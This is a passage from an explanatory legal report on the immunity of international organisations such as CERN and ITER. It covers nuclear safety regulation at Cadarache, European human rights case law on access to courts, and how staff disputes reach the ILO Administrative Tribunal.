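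ITER also adopted a new plan in 2024, under which it will run the machine in phases and use what it learns in each to demonstrate the safety of the next. It proposed this because it could not yet provide a conclusive safety case for the project's whole lifetime. The ASN report on 2024 called the approach appropriate for an experimental project, but warned that ITER might complete one phase and then be unable to show that the next was safe. This is also a risk for the regulator, which would find it harder to refuse permission once seven members had spent many billions on the machine.

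ITER's 2025 safety report describes a "constructive and regular" dialogue with ASNR. But in its own report on 2025, ASNR found that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work and was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes. ASNR carried out five inspections in 2025, the same number as ASN in 2024 and the lowest in the range that France and ITER agreed in 2007.

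The regulator, ASN, has nevertheless constrained ITER in practice. It refused a permission ITER had asked for, and almost four years later ITER still planned to apply again instead of going ahead without it. France did not need its emergency powers. Withholding a permission doesn't require collecting a fine or enforcing a judgment, which is where immunity would cause difficulties. But the power to suspend operations has not had a real test, because there is no working reactor to shut down.

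### Were the rules meant for a different kind of reactor?

Supporters of fusion often object that regulators treat it too much like fission, the splitting of atoms in ordinary nuclear power plants. The best example at ITER is the vacuum vessel, which was classified in 2009 as nuclear pressure equipment in the strictest category, IV, according to the ITER Organization's *Courrier de demande de l'exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER*. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explains that this classification comes from fission reactors cooled by pressurised water, where pressure is the main load on the vessel. ITER's vessel has cooling water between its double walls, but its main loads are electromagnetic forces.

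ITER asked for an exemption in March 2025, and the regulator granted it on 14 April 2026, after a two-week public consultation. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) cites the headquarters agreement among its legal grounds and accepts that pressure is not a significant factor in the vessel's design. ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, called the change "very important for the timely progress" of the project, and the ITER Council expected it to save time and money.

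The decision still regulates the vessel. ITER has twelve months to submit a list of safety requirements for it, based on recognised codes or standards. An accredited outside body must check the vessel's manufacture and installation, and ITER must define which weld defects it will accept, with limits that rule out a sudden rupture. At least a year before the first experiments, ITER must also submit a plan for monitoring the vessel in use. ITER writes the detailed requirements and appoints the outside body itself, so the strength of these controls depends heavily on how closely ASNR examines what ITER submits.

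ASNR denies that French law is unsuited to fusion in general. In its report on 2025, ASNR argues that French rules can adapt to new kinds of installation because they mostly set safety objectives instead of detailed technical standards. The vessel decision gives this argument some support, because ASNR did not need a new law and used an existing exclusion. That exclusion covers equipment in which pressure matters little, which can include turbines and pumps.

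Other countries treat fusion differently. Britain regulates fusion machines like other uses of radioactive materials outside the nuclear sector, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed rules that do not depend on the technology. Grammatico-Vidal notes that even France did not apply nuclear law to Tore Supra, an earlier tokamak at Cadarache, but suggests that smaller machines may contain too little radioactive material for it to apply.

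The objection is convincing for the vacuum vessel, which ASNR now agrees was in the wrong category, but it does not explain the 2022 refusal. Any regulator would want to know whether the floor can carry the machine and whether workers will be safe from neutrons, whatever kind of reaction produces them. It is also hard to blame the regulator alone for the vessel's seventeen years in the wrong category, since ASNR decided within about thirteen months of ITER's request.

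### What people near ITER can do

All these powers belong to French authorities. Article 14 does not allow private people to sue ITER for breaching French safety law, because such a breach is not among the exceptions to ITER's immunity.

Suppose the reactor is running and a farmer near Cadarache believes ITER has let tritium into her irrigation water. She can complain to ASNR, which can inspect the site, demand corrections and, if necessary, order ITER to suspend operations. But if she sues ITER for damages in Aix-en-Provence, ITER can plead immunity even if ASNR has confirmed the leak. Although ITER has promised by treaty to compensate people, the judge would normally have to dismiss the case unless all seven members agreed to a waiver.

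She could have more success against the regulator. ASNR is a French public authority without international immunity, and French administrative courts generally let people challenge official decisions that affect them. If ASNR licensed a discharge that she considered dangerous, or refused to act on her complaint, she could ask a court to overturn its decision. A ruling in her favour might force ASNR to act against ITER, but it would not oblige ITER to compensate her for her crops.

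## When will a national court set an organisation's immunity aside?

A farmer who believes ITER has contaminated her water, or a Geneva firm whose letters CERN ignores, could still challenge immunity by arguing that a court must hear the claim because no one else will. In Europe this argument rests on human rights law, and a few national courts have accepted it. American courts instead ask whether the claim concerns commercial activity with a close enough link to the United States.

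Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a hearing by a tribunal when their civil rights are in dispute. Switzerland, France and Germany are parties to the convention, but they have also promised other states that their courts will not hear most claims against certain organisations. A judge who keeps that promise by dismissing a claim may therefore breach the convention. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides complaints that a state has broken the convention, first ruled on this conflict in 1999.

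### The programmers in Darmstadt

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, began working at the European Space Agency's (ESA) operations centre in Darmstadt in 1977. ESA never employed them directly. A British firm lent them to ESA, an Irish firm later took over their contracts, and for some years they worked through their own companies. Their work in Darmstadt stayed the same throughout. In October 1990 the Irish firm told them it would end the arrangement at the end of the year.

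Under German law, if a firm hires out workers without a permit, its contracts with them are void and the business that uses the workers becomes their employer. Waite and Kennedy argued that this law had made them employees of ESA, and they sued the agency in the Darmstadt labour court. ESA pleaded immunity, and German labour courts at three levels agreed that they could not hear the case. The two men also asked ESA's Council to waive the immunity. The Council had much the same duty to do so as ITER's Council has, but it refused.

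At the European Court of Human Rights, Waite and Kennedy argued that access to a court means little if the court never reaches the merits. The judges asked whether Germany's restriction on access had a legitimate aim and was proportionate to it. They accepted that the aim was legitimate, because immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments. They said a "material factor" in proportionality was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights".

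The court found two such means. The programmers could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board for staff disputes, which could itself have decided whether they counted as staff, or they could have claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The court also reasoned more broadly that the proportionality test could not be used to force an organisation into national courts over working conditions set by national labour law. It unanimously found no breach of Article 6.

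The court's vote was unanimous, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints first, had found no breach by only 17 votes to 15. One dissenter thought it disproportionate to remove the whole matter from judicial review merely to spare ESA unwanted litigation.

Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza, in *International Organisations and Immunity from Jurisdiction*, doubt that the court looked closely enough at the Appeals Board's independence. They also point out that the board might have rejected the men as non-staff after the German courts had already turned them away. The second criticism is fair, because the court never established that the board would have heard them. The claim against the hiring firms was a stronger alternative. A research report by the European Court of Human Rights (2025) notes that Beer and Regan, two other ESA workers who lost a parallel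 case on the same day, had settled with the firms that had hired them out.

### Why the defendant is a state

Waite and Kennedy had a dispute with ESA, but their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights was against Germany. International organisations are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court rejects any complaint made directly against one. States remain responsible for what their own courts do, including when a German court dismisses a claim because ESA is immune. They cannot escape that responsibility by handing some of their work to an organisation.

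A claimant therefore needs such an act by a state. If an employee complains only that an organisation's internal tribunal decided wrongly, the court normally rejects the case, even if the organisation has its headquarters in the country concerned.

There is a narrow exception for flaws in the design of an internal tribunal. In 2009 the court considered a complaint by Gasparini, an Italian employee of NATO in Brussels, that NATO's appeals board held no public hearings and that NATO's governing council appointed the board's members. Italy and Belgium could in principle have been responsible, because they had approved the board's rules. But the court asked only whether they could have believed in good faith that the rules did not flagrantly contradict the convention, and found that they could.

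If CERN pleaded immunity in Geneva, the unpaid supplier would therefore have to bring its complaint against Switzerland. In a case about ITER, the obvious defendant is France, because none of ITER's seven members is a party to the convention. Russia was a party until 2022, and Euratom has never joined. If the supplier won, the Strasbourg court could declare that the state had violated Article 6 and order it to pay compensation, but the ruling would not lift the organisation's immunity or oblige the organisation to pay.

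### What counts as a reasonable alternative?

The Strasbourg court has accepted alternatives to national courts that claimants considered poor or even useless. Its 2025 report covers rulings up to July of that year and describes no employment case in which the court found that an organisation's immunity had violated Article 6.

In *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that a late offer of arbitration was enough to justify upholding an organisation's immunity. Roland Klausecker, a mechanical engineer, had lost his left hand, his left eye and part of the fingers of his right hand in an accident at 18. In 2005 he passed the professional tests for a job at the European Patent Office in Munich. The office belongs to the European Patent Organisation, an intergovernmental body with much the same immunity as CERN. It rejected him after a doctor found that he could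 do the work, but that constant strain on his right hand might lead to absences or early retirement.

Klausecker considered this discrimination, but he could not find anyone to judge his complaint. The office accepted internal appeals only from staff. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused the case in 2006, reasoning that hiring him would have had legal effects in Germany, but declining to hire him was an internal matter of the organisation. The ILO Administrative Tribunal (ILOAT) could not hear complaints from rejected applicants either. The tribunal said this left a "legal vacuum", and urged the organisation to waive its immunity or agree to arbitration.

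Within a month of that judgment, and two years after rejecting Klausecker, the patent office offered him arbitration. It would pay three arbitrators, who would apply the same law as ILOAT and hear him in private. He declined, partly because the hearing would not be public. The Strasbourg court held that the offer had given him a reasonable alternative. It also said it knew of no trend in international law towards narrower immunity for organisations, although there was one for states.

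Other claimants lost because they had not used an available procedure. In 2013 the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint by Chapman, who had asked a Belgian court to recognise a permanent employment contract with NATO without first going to NATO's appeals board. In 2015 it rejected one by Kokashvili, whose contract with the OSCE, a European security organisation, had ended after she took maternity leave. Georgian courts had heard her case and applied Georgian labour law, but after the foreign ministry intervened, nobody enforced the judgment. The Strasbourg court accepted this because she could have used the OSCE's internal review procedure.

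These rulings help CERN and ITER. If a rejected job applicant sued CERN in Geneva, for example, CERN could apparently strengthen its claim to immunity by offering arbitration after the dispute had begun. The applicant would take a considerable risk by refusing.

### Srebrenica

This leaves open what should happen when a claimant has no other recourse. The European Court of Human Rights faced that question in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a United Nations-declared "safe area" guarded by a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers, and killed more than 7,000 men and boys. Relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune.

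The Strasbourg court accepted that the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN. A 1993 agreement on the peacekeepers' status provided for a claims commission, but apparently nobody set one up. The court still rejected the complaint. It held that the lack of an alternative does not automatically make immunity a violation of Article 6, and that the Netherlands was not responsible for the UN's failure to create one. It also held that the gravity of an allegation, even one of genocide, does not remove immunity from a civil suit.

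After this ruling, "reasonable alternative means" could no longer be a strict condition for immunity. What the ruling means for a laboratory depends on how far it applies beyond the UN. A lawyer for CERN would cite the court's general statement that an organisation may be immune even if the claimant has no remedy. But the court also gave a more specific reason. The Security Council had authorised the mission under its powers to keep international peace, and the judges did not want individual states to interfere with such missions through their courts. They called the case "fundamentally different" from earlier ones.

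If CERN left a supplier with no forum, Switzerland would have a weaker defence at the European Court of Human Rights than the Netherlands had over Srebrenica, because building a particle accelerator isn't comparable to a peacekeeping mission under the Security Council. The court's own researchers also warn that the special features of Srebrenica make it hard to compare with employment disputes. But the court has yet to rule against a state in a case like the supplier's.

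The relatives had some success against the Netherlands itself, which had no immunity in its own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for a tenth of the losses from about 350 of the deaths.

### Courts that refused immunity

Strasbourg sets only a minimum, and national judges can apply Article 6 more strictly. They have sometimes done so, mostly for employees.

In France, an employee named Degboe sued the African Development Bank after being dismissed. When the dispute arose, the bank had no tribunal that could judge it. In the *African Development Bank Case* (2005), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, refused the bank immunity. It reasoned that a person who cannot reach any judge suffers a denial of justice, and that French courts may then hear the case if it has some connection with France, which here was Degboe's French nationality.

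Ten years earlier, the same court had ruled on a claim for unpaid compensation by a former senior official of the Western European Union, a defence organisation. According to Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza, the court granted the organisation immunity even though the official had no available alternative, partly to avoid reducing the immunities of international organisations to almost nothing. The 2005 ruling thus gave claimants in France a new argument.

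That argument could matter a good deal at ITER, since people harmed near Cadarache would naturally sue in French courts. If the farmer had nowhere to claim for her crops, she could argue that she was as badly off as Degboe. Her case would still be harder to win, because she isn't an employee and French judges might hesitate to extend the ruling to claims for environmental damage, which could be much larger than a severance payment.

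The Western European Union was also the defendant in Belgium's best-known case, in which Siedler, a former employee, sued it over compensation for dismissal. Unlike the African Development Bank, the organisation had an appeals commission for its staff, but the Brussels labour appeal court found the commission's procedures inadequate and refused immunity. A council of the member governments appointed the commissioners for only two years at a time, and the rules did not guarantee public hearings or allow a party to challenge a biased commissioner. On 21 December 2009 Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld the refusal because such short appointments tied the commission too closely to the organisation.

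Seven months earlier, the Strasbourg court had accepted NATO's appeals board in Gasparini's case, although a council of governments appointed its members too and its hearings were private. The two bodies differed in some ways; NATO's rules, for instance, required members from outside the organisation. But the results probably differed more because the courts applied different tests. The Belgian court judged for itself whether the commission was independent, whereas the Strasbourg court looked only for a flagrant defect.

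International organisations can still have immunity in Belgium after Siedler. According to Kelley Drye's *Belgian Court Decision on Jurisdictional Immunity of International Organizations in Employment Disputes*, Belgian courts refused immunity in several employment cases because they took a strict view of what counts as a reasonable alternative remedy. But Lagerwall and Louwette (2014) found that Belgian judges sometimes grant immunity even when there is no alternative remedy, if the organisation needs immunity to function properly. An employee in Brussels therefore cannot be sure of a hearing, even where no other forum exists.

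### The patent office unions in The Hague

Dutch lower courts went further than Belgian courts in setting immunity aside, until the Dutch Supreme Court stopped them. Two staff unions at the European Patent Office sued its parent organisation, arguing that new rules unlawfully restricted the right to strike. They also wanted to take part in collective bargaining. The organisation claimed immunity, but a district judge in The Hague rejected the claim in 2014.

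The Hague Appeal Court agreed in 2015 and ordered the organisation to stop applying the strike rules, admit the unions to collective bargaining and give them unrestricted access to its email system. The Dutch foreign minister intervened because he believed the ruling would make the Netherlands break its treaty obligations, and the Dutch state joined the organisation's appeal.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands overturned the ruling in January 2017. Its summary, *Dutch courts have no jurisdiction in European Patent Organisation dispute* (2017), explains that the court accepted the reasonable alternative means test but found that the unions, like Waite and Kennedy, had such means, because employees and staff representatives could use the organisation's internal procedure and then go to ILOAT. The unions took a complaint against the Netherlands to the European Court of Human Rights, according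 to *Staff unions VEOB and SUEPO take case about strike to ECHR*, an announcement by the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

The Supreme Court's reasoning is weak on one point. The unions wanted to bargain on behalf of their members, and an individual employee's challenge to a pay deduction after a strike is a poor substitute for letting the union itself argue that it has a right to negotiate. However, the Appeal Court's orders would have let judges in one member state set aside strike rules that an organisation of 38 states had adopted, which is a clear example of what immunity is supposed to prevent.

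### Is immunity absolute in Switzerland?

Swiss courts can hear claims over a foreign state's commercial acts, but they make no such exception for international organisations. Giroud and Vallélian write in *Quick Answers on State Immunity* that an organisation's immunity is "in principle absolute" and covers everything it does, because all its activities must be closely related to its purpose.

The word "absolute" is slightly misleading. Giroud and Vallélian explain in their October 2025 guide that an organisation with this immunity must offer another way to settle private-law disputes. If it has no suitable procedure, or its procedure cannot provide any relief, the claimant may in principle sue in Swiss courts. They derive this rule from Article 6 and cite several Swiss rulings, the most recent by the Federal Administrative Court on 7 July 2025. Arbitration is sufficient if it meets the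 convention's minimum standards of fairness. It was available to the contractors in the 1992 and 2004 rulings on CERN.

The Geneva pump supplier whose contract has no arbitration clause therefore has a better argument for setting CERN's immunity aside than the text of the 1955 agreement suggests. It would have to show that CERN had offered no adequate way to resolve the dispute, and CERN could probably defeat the claim by agreeing to arbitrate. Still, the threat of a lawsuit might at least get CERN to answer the supplier's letters.

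### The American route

American judges decide immunity mainly by the type of claim, and they do not apply the European Convention. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which was then almost complete. In 1976 Congress added an exception to foreign governments' immunity for commercial activity, but it was unclear whether the exception also applied to organisations. In 1998 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it did not.

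The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private business, is based in Washington. In 2008 it agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the plant followed an environmental plan. Budha Ismail Jam and other local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted the surrounding land, air and water. The IFC's internal watchdog had criticised its supervision of the project. The villagers sued the IFC in Washington, arguing among other things that it had been negligent.

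The Supreme Court ruled for the villagers by seven votes to one. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Congress had wanted to protect organisations from interference by national courts. He worried about development banks in particular, since much of their ordinary work counts as commercial. The majority replied that states could still grant an organisation broader immunity in its founding treaty.

The villagers had won the right to argue that the IFC was not immune, but they lost that argument when the case returned to the lower courts. Under the 1976 rules, a lawsuit must be based on commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. The villagers pointed to the IFC's decisions in Washington, but in 2020 the district court held that the suit was based on the operation of a power plant in India, and the appeals court agreed in 2021. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to hear the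 case again, so no American court decided whether the IFC had been negligent.

The American rule can therefore help some people whom the European one would not. A supplier in Ohio with a commercial claim against ITER doesn't have to show that it has no other forum, although an arbitration clause in its contract would probably keep it out of court. But a farmer in Provence harmed by ITER would have the same problem as the villagers in Gujarat, because the harm and its immediate causes would be outside the United States.

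### Should immunity depend on an alternative remedy?

The main argument for strict immunity is still that, without it, a host state's judges could steer a body that belongs to all its members. In *Waite and Kennedy*, the German government added that organisations need uniform internal rules, which would be hard to maintain if they had to adapt to the labour law of every country where they employ people.

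Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza accept that organisations need protection from interference by their hosts, but deny that this requires immunity for every kind of act. States once made similar claims about their sovereignty, and they still function even though they can be sued over unpaid bills. They would restrict immunity where a dispute does not affect how the organisation functions. They also find it contradictory that an organisation may justify its broad immunity by pointing to arbitration, and then plead immunity when the other party asks a court to help set up the arbitral tribunal or review its award.

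The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cases. The Hague Appeal Court's orders would have changed how the patent office dealt with its unions, and perhaps its relations with staff in other countries too. A severance payment to one former employee would hardly have given Belgium control over the Western European Union. The argument that such rulings let host states control organisations is therefore much stronger against the Hague orders than against the severance payment.

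Making immunity depend on an alternative to national courts also leaves organisations with much control. They can avoid those courts by providing a fair procedure of their own, and can choose one that suits them, with international arbitrators and their own staff rules. The patent office kept its immunity from Klausecker's claim this way. If courts uphold immunity whether or not an alternative exists, organisations have less reason to provide one, even if a treaty obliges them to, because the claimant cannot enforce that duty.

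The conditional approach is difficult to apply because a judge, usually in the host state, has to decide whether the procedure is fair. Belgian judges rejected a staff commission that the European Court of Human Rights might well have accepted. CERN has two host states, whose courts could reach different conclusions about the same procedure. A judge who wanted to influence an organisation could also set standards so high that no internal tribunal would meet them.

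The rule in Degboe is easier to defend than the one in Siedler, because a judge can check whether a claimant has any forum without telling the organisation how to run it. Assessing how long its judges serve, as in Siedler, is more intrusive, but ignoring quality would let an organisation keep its immunity by setting up a tribunal that always ruled in its favour. The Strasbourg court looks for manifest defects, which is a workable compromise where a tribunal exists. This approach helps a claimant with no tribunal much less, because since Srebrenica the court has left open when, if ever, the lack of a forum is enough by itself to set immunity aside.

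## What can staff and other workers do in a dispute with CERN or ITER?

Employees of CERN and ITER can take disputes about their jobs to the ILO Administrative Tribunal (ILOAT) in Geneva. This makes it hard for them to persuade a national court that they have no reasonable alternative to suing there. CERN's visiting scientists can also use the tribunal for some disputes. Contractors' employees cannot, but they can sue their employers, which have no immunity, in ordinary labour courts. Rejected job applicants are in the weakest position.

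### From the decision to the internal appeal

An engineer whom CERN refuses to promote has to complain to CERN itself before she can go to the tribunal. *CERN's internal justice system and its reform* (Evrard and Salomon, 2025), a presentation for the CERN Staff Association, says staff had 30 days to ask the Director-General for a review, who then had 60 days to answer. They could appeal against the answer, or skip the review and appeal within 60 days of the original decision. CERN could apply its decision in the meantime.

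An appeal went to the Joint Advisory Appeals Board, a panel of three CERN staff members. The Director-General chose one, the Staff Association chose another, and those two chose the chair from a list. The board could call witnesses, but heard them in private. Under CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), as updated in 2016, the engineer could bring a current or former member of CERN's personnel to help her at the hearing, but not an outside lawyer. The board then made a recommendation to the Director-General, who made the final decision and had to give reasons for departing from the board's advice. The process could take six to twelve months.

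The obvious weakness is that CERN refuses the promotion in the Director-General's name, and the Director-General also decides the appeal. The Staff Association complained of conflicts of interest and had been asking for reform since 2017. A revised chapter on disputes in CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* took effect on 1 July 2026. That year, CERN advertised for outside lawyers to chair the appeals board and the disciplinary board. Nobody who has worked for CERN can hold these posts, and the chairs cannot take a staff job there afterwards. But two of the three members of each panel are still CERN staff, the Director-General appoints the chairs, and the boards still only give advice.

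Some decisions go straight to ILOAT with no internal appeal, including dismissals during probation or for particularly serious misconduct, and decisions that follow advice from the disciplinary or disability board. This is odd, because some of these decisions are among the most serious an employee can face. The disciplinary and disability boards have at least already looked at the cases they advise on, but no board has heard the case of someone whom CERN dismisses during probation.

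Slides from the ILO Administrative Tribunal list ITER among the organisations under its jurisdiction. ITER employees have to use up their internal remedies and obtain a final decision before the tribunal will hear their complaints.

### How the tribunal works

The engineer has 90 days from the final decision to file her complaint. If her organisation doesn't answer a claim within 60 days, the tribunal's Statute lets her treat the silence as a refusal, and the 90 days run from the end of that period. The tribunal applies these limits strictly, so even a strong case will normally fail if she files it a week late.

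The rest of the procedure is in writing. The complainant files a brief, CERN replies, she answers the reply, and CERN may respond once more. The judges then deliberate in private and publish their judgment with reasons, usually without having met the parties.

They apply mostly the organisation's own law. Vargas, the tribunal's Registrar (its chief administrator), describes it in *International Administrative Law and Dispute Resolution* (2026) as a self-contained system of staff rules, internal circulars and general principles of law, with only a limited role for national law. A French rule on notice periods therefore would not help the engineer unless CERN's rules contained something similar. General principles such as equal treatment, the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons help her more, because an organisation cannot avoid them by leaving them out of its staff rules.

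The tribunal checks only whether a decision was lawful. If CERN's managers considered the engineer's work and found it not quite good enough for promotion, the judges will normally accept that, even if they might have promoted her. They intervene if someone without the authority to make the decision made it, or if CERN broke its own procedure, overlooked an essential fact, drew a plainly mistaken conclusion from the facts, or acted out of bias.

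If she wins, the tribunal can cancel the refusal, send the matter back to CERN for a new decision, or award her money. If CERN does not comply, she cannot seize its property, but she can go back to the tribunal and ask for an order.

If she loses, she cannot appeal. The tribunal can review its own judgment on narrow grounds, such as a newly discovered fact or a failure to rule on one of her claims, but not because she thinks it got the law wrong. The European Court of Human Rights will not normally help her either.

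Until 2016, an organisation's governing board, but not its staff, could challenge an ILOAT judgment by asking the International Court of Justice for a binding opinion on whether the tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction or made a fundamental procedural error. The court criticised this inequality in a 2012 case about the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and the International Labour Conference later abolished the procedure. CERN and ITER probably never had access to it, because only UN bodies and organisations that the General Assembly has authorised can request the court's advisory opinions.

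### Judgments about CERN

In February 2010 the tribunal ruled for a CERN employee who had applied for a long-term contract. CERN had told him it would consider him for six positions but considered him for only one. CERN's *Tu patere legem quam ipse fecisti* (2010) takes its title from the Latin maxim the tribunal relied on, which means that an authority must obey its own rules until it changes them. A year earlier, the tribunal had upheld CERN's contract policy in two other cases. CERN could therefore have a strict policy on long-term contracts, but had to apply it as announced.

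The tribunal issued seven judgments about CERN in 2024. CERN's *2024 Annual Report* on disputes and discipline summarises them:

| Judgment | Complaint filed | What the employee challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4740 | March 2021 | Job classification after a career review | Dismissed |
| 4900 | January 2021 and January 2022 | Rejection of internal appeals about harassment | Damages and legal costs, but no new investigation |
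| 4901 | February 2021 | A "fair" performance rating | Dismissed |
| 4902 | July 2021 | A "fair" performance rating | Dismissed |
| 4903 | April 2020 | Refusal of an indefinite contract | Dismissed |
| 4904 | July 2021 | Refusal to recognise total disability | Dismissed |
| 4905 | November 2021 and March 2023 | Compensation after an accident at work | Legal costs, and CERN had to re-examine the case |

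The two employees who won did so because CERN had not followed a proper procedure or its own rules. In Judgment 4905, a former staff member had received money from an insurer after an accident at work, and CERN had set a further indemnity for physical damage at a rate of 15%. The tribunal found that CERN had not correctly applied its rules for calculating the indemnity. It did not set a new rate, so CERN had to decide again, and its new decision might not be more generous.

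In Judgment 4900, the tribunal found flaws in how CERN had investigated harassment allegations and awarded the employee damages for them, but decided not to order another investigation. That may have been sensible, because the first complaint was more than three years old and memories fade. But it left the employee without a reliable finding on whether the harassment had happened.

CERN's report gives no amounts for either case, but a recent judgment about Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives some idea of the size of awards. In July 2026, according to Union Syndicale's *The Ruling that Redefines Eurocontrol's Evaluation Rules*, the tribunal found several procedural faults in an employee's performance review and awarded him €7,000 for emotional distress, including €2,000 for Eurocontrol's delay of almost two and a half years in dealing with his complaint. Sums like these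 will not deter a large organisation, though losing may embarrass it into changing its procedures.

Some employees get what they want without a judgment. One staff member complained to the tribunal in 2023 after CERN refused to recognise a disability. The tribunal suspended the case so that the two sides could talk. The disability board then reconsidered and recommended recognising total disability, and the Director-General agreed in July 2024. The employee, who had in effect won, withdrew the complaint.

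### Judgments about ITER

In Judgment 4272, a man challenged his dismissal by ITER's Director-General. According to IALD, a website on international administrative law, the tribunal summarily rejected his complaint as "clearly irreceivable", meaning that it did not meet the conditions for being heard. The tribunal therefore did not rule on whether the dismissal was justified. ITER did not have to defend it either, because the tribunal does not ask the organisation for a reply under this procedure.

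An ITER employee complained internally of harassment and abuse of authority, and ITER rejected the complaint. In Judgment 4679, the tribunal found, on the evidence before it, that no abuse of authority had occurred. FICSA's *Proving abuse of authority*, a guide by a federation of international staff associations, lists this judgment alongside similar claims that failed against Eurocontrol and the World Health Organization. It also lists claims that succeeded against the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the European Patent Office. An employee who alleges abuse of authority has to prove an improper motive, which is difficult when the managers accused wrote most of the documents.

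These two losses illustrate two common obstacles for ITER staff: getting the tribunal to consider the complaint and proving what a manager intended. They do not show that staff always lose.

### Is the tribunal good enough?

Evrard and Salomon counted 102 complaints to ILOAT about CERN from 2014 to 2023, of which only three succeeded. Internal appeals succeeded even less often, about four times out of 254. But a few mass protests distort these figures. Staff filed 198 of the internal appeals in 2020 and 67 of the tribunal complaints in 2021. Without those years, the success rates would be about 7% for internal appeals and 9% for the tribunal.

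Even these rates are probably too low, because they count withdrawn complaints as failures. In one dispute over tax certificates, 59 people complained to the tribunal and 54 later withdrew, because CERN would have to apply a ruling on the remaining cases to everyone in the same situation. Confidential settlements also count as withdrawals. In 2024, two of the seven judgments went at least partly in the employee's favour, but seven are too few to show a trend.

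A low success rate does not prove that a tribunal is unfair. Evrard and Salomon suggest that CERN tends to correct obvious mistakes early, which would leave the judges with mostly weaker or more doubtful cases. In 2024, for example, CERN granted a new staff member an allowance after a review, and settled a young researcher's claim for a spouse's travel costs from the United States. But Evrard and Salomon are concerned that professional lawyers defend CERN while employees often have no lawyer, and that the decisions depend mainly on form rather than substance.

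The length of proceedings is harder to defend. CERN gives exact dates for the five complaints dismissed in 2024, and those employees had waited between two years and ten months and four years and three months after filing, not counting the internal appeal. An employee who challenges the refusal of an indefinite contract may have left CERN, moved country and found another job by the time the tribunal rules. In its 2004 Protocol, CERN promised its member states "timely" settlement of such disputes, and four years is hard to reconcile with that. Most of the delay occurs at the tribunal, so CERN's new appeals board will do little to shorten it.

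The tribunal can hold oral hearings, but it almost never does. This matters little in a dispute about how to read a staff rule, but much more in a harassment case, where the outcome may depend on which of two people is telling the truth. Judges who hear neither of them have to rely on the organisation's own investigation. If that investigation was poor, as in Judgment 4900, the tribunal can criticise it but has little other evidence to use.

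The tribunal may also not be fully independent, because organisations choose to accept its jurisdiction, pay the costs of the cases against them and can leave if they dislike the results. Judges who wanted to keep their court busy might therefore go easy on employers. In its article *ILO Tribunal*, USF, a federation of unions for European and international civil servants, asks whether the tribunal can still be trusted, and points out that staff of the European Patent Office have no other external court.

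Vargas argues that the tribunal is more than a "Second-Best Solution". He notes that its seven judges have all served, or still serve, on supreme courts. The International Labour Conference appoints them, so neither CERN nor ITER can pick its own judge. He also argues that arbitration is poorly suited to staff disputes because it is confidential, produces no consistent case law and depends on consent that employees do not really give. National courts would treat colleagues differently depending on where they worked. He acknowledges that the tribunal's caseload is rising and mentions shorter pleadings, electronic filing and summary procedures as remedies for delay.

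The threat of leaving seems weaker for CERN than for most organisations, because the Protocol obliges it to use ILOAT or a similar tribunal. Its Council could change tribunals but not do without one. Organisations are also not leaving ILOAT in large numbers, and its membership rose from 59 to 61 in November 2025. Judges may still feel some pressure, but comparing how the tribunal treats organisations that might leave with how it treats the rest would provide better evidence of this than the low success rate.

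ILOAT is much more independent than the appeals commission whose shortcomings led Belgian courts to deny the Western European Union immunity. A CERN or ITER employee would therefore probably fail if they asked a national court to step in because ILOAT is slow or hears no witnesses.

### Visiting scientists

Most of the people who do research at CERN are not its employees. In 2012 it had almost 3,000 employees and about 10,000 visiting scientists, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012). A university or research institute usually employs and pays the visitors, and CERN gives them a "contract of association".

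CERN's Staff Rules cover employees and also these associated members of the personnel, who can appeal internally against decisions that affect the conditions of their association. They also count as "officials" under the Protocol, so its provision for a tribunal to hear staff disputes applies to them.

Suppose a physicist employed by the University of Bologna works on an LHC detector. If Bologna cuts her salary, she has to sue the university in Italy, and CERN's immunity is irrelevant. If CERN cuts her subsistence allowance or ends her association, she can complain within CERN and then try ILOAT. CERN's decision can damage her career even though Bologna still employs her, because she may lose access to the experiment her research depends on.

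The tribunal may not hear every such complaint. Vargas lists only current officials, former officials and people who derive rights from deceased officials as having access to it. Associated members brought the tax certificate dispute, and the tribunal rejected one of their complaints as irreceivable. At the end of 2024, four other complaints from that dispute had been pending for more than four years, and two similar ones from 2022 were also pending. In 2026 CERN revised its circular on categories of personnel to clarify the legal links between associated members and their home institutions, which should make it easier to tell whom to complain about.

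### Contractors' employees at CERN

CERN hires firms to guard its site, clean its offices and maintain its lifts. These firms' employees are not members of CERN's personnel, so CERN's rules allow the Director-General to reject any internal appeal from them, and they cannot bring a case to ILOAT. They can sue their own employer in a French or Swiss labour court, because CERN's immunity does not cover the firms.

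For many years, it was difficult to know which country's law the employer had to follow. Each country's law applied on its own part of the site, so a cleaner who worked in a Swiss building in the morning and a French one in the afternoon was in principle under Swiss law and then French law, with different rules on wages, hours and leave. The government of Geneva called this system unmanageable and almost impossible to monitor. Some firms did not follow it strictly, and their workers repeatedly went on strike and halted parts of CERN's work to make CERN put pressure on the firms.

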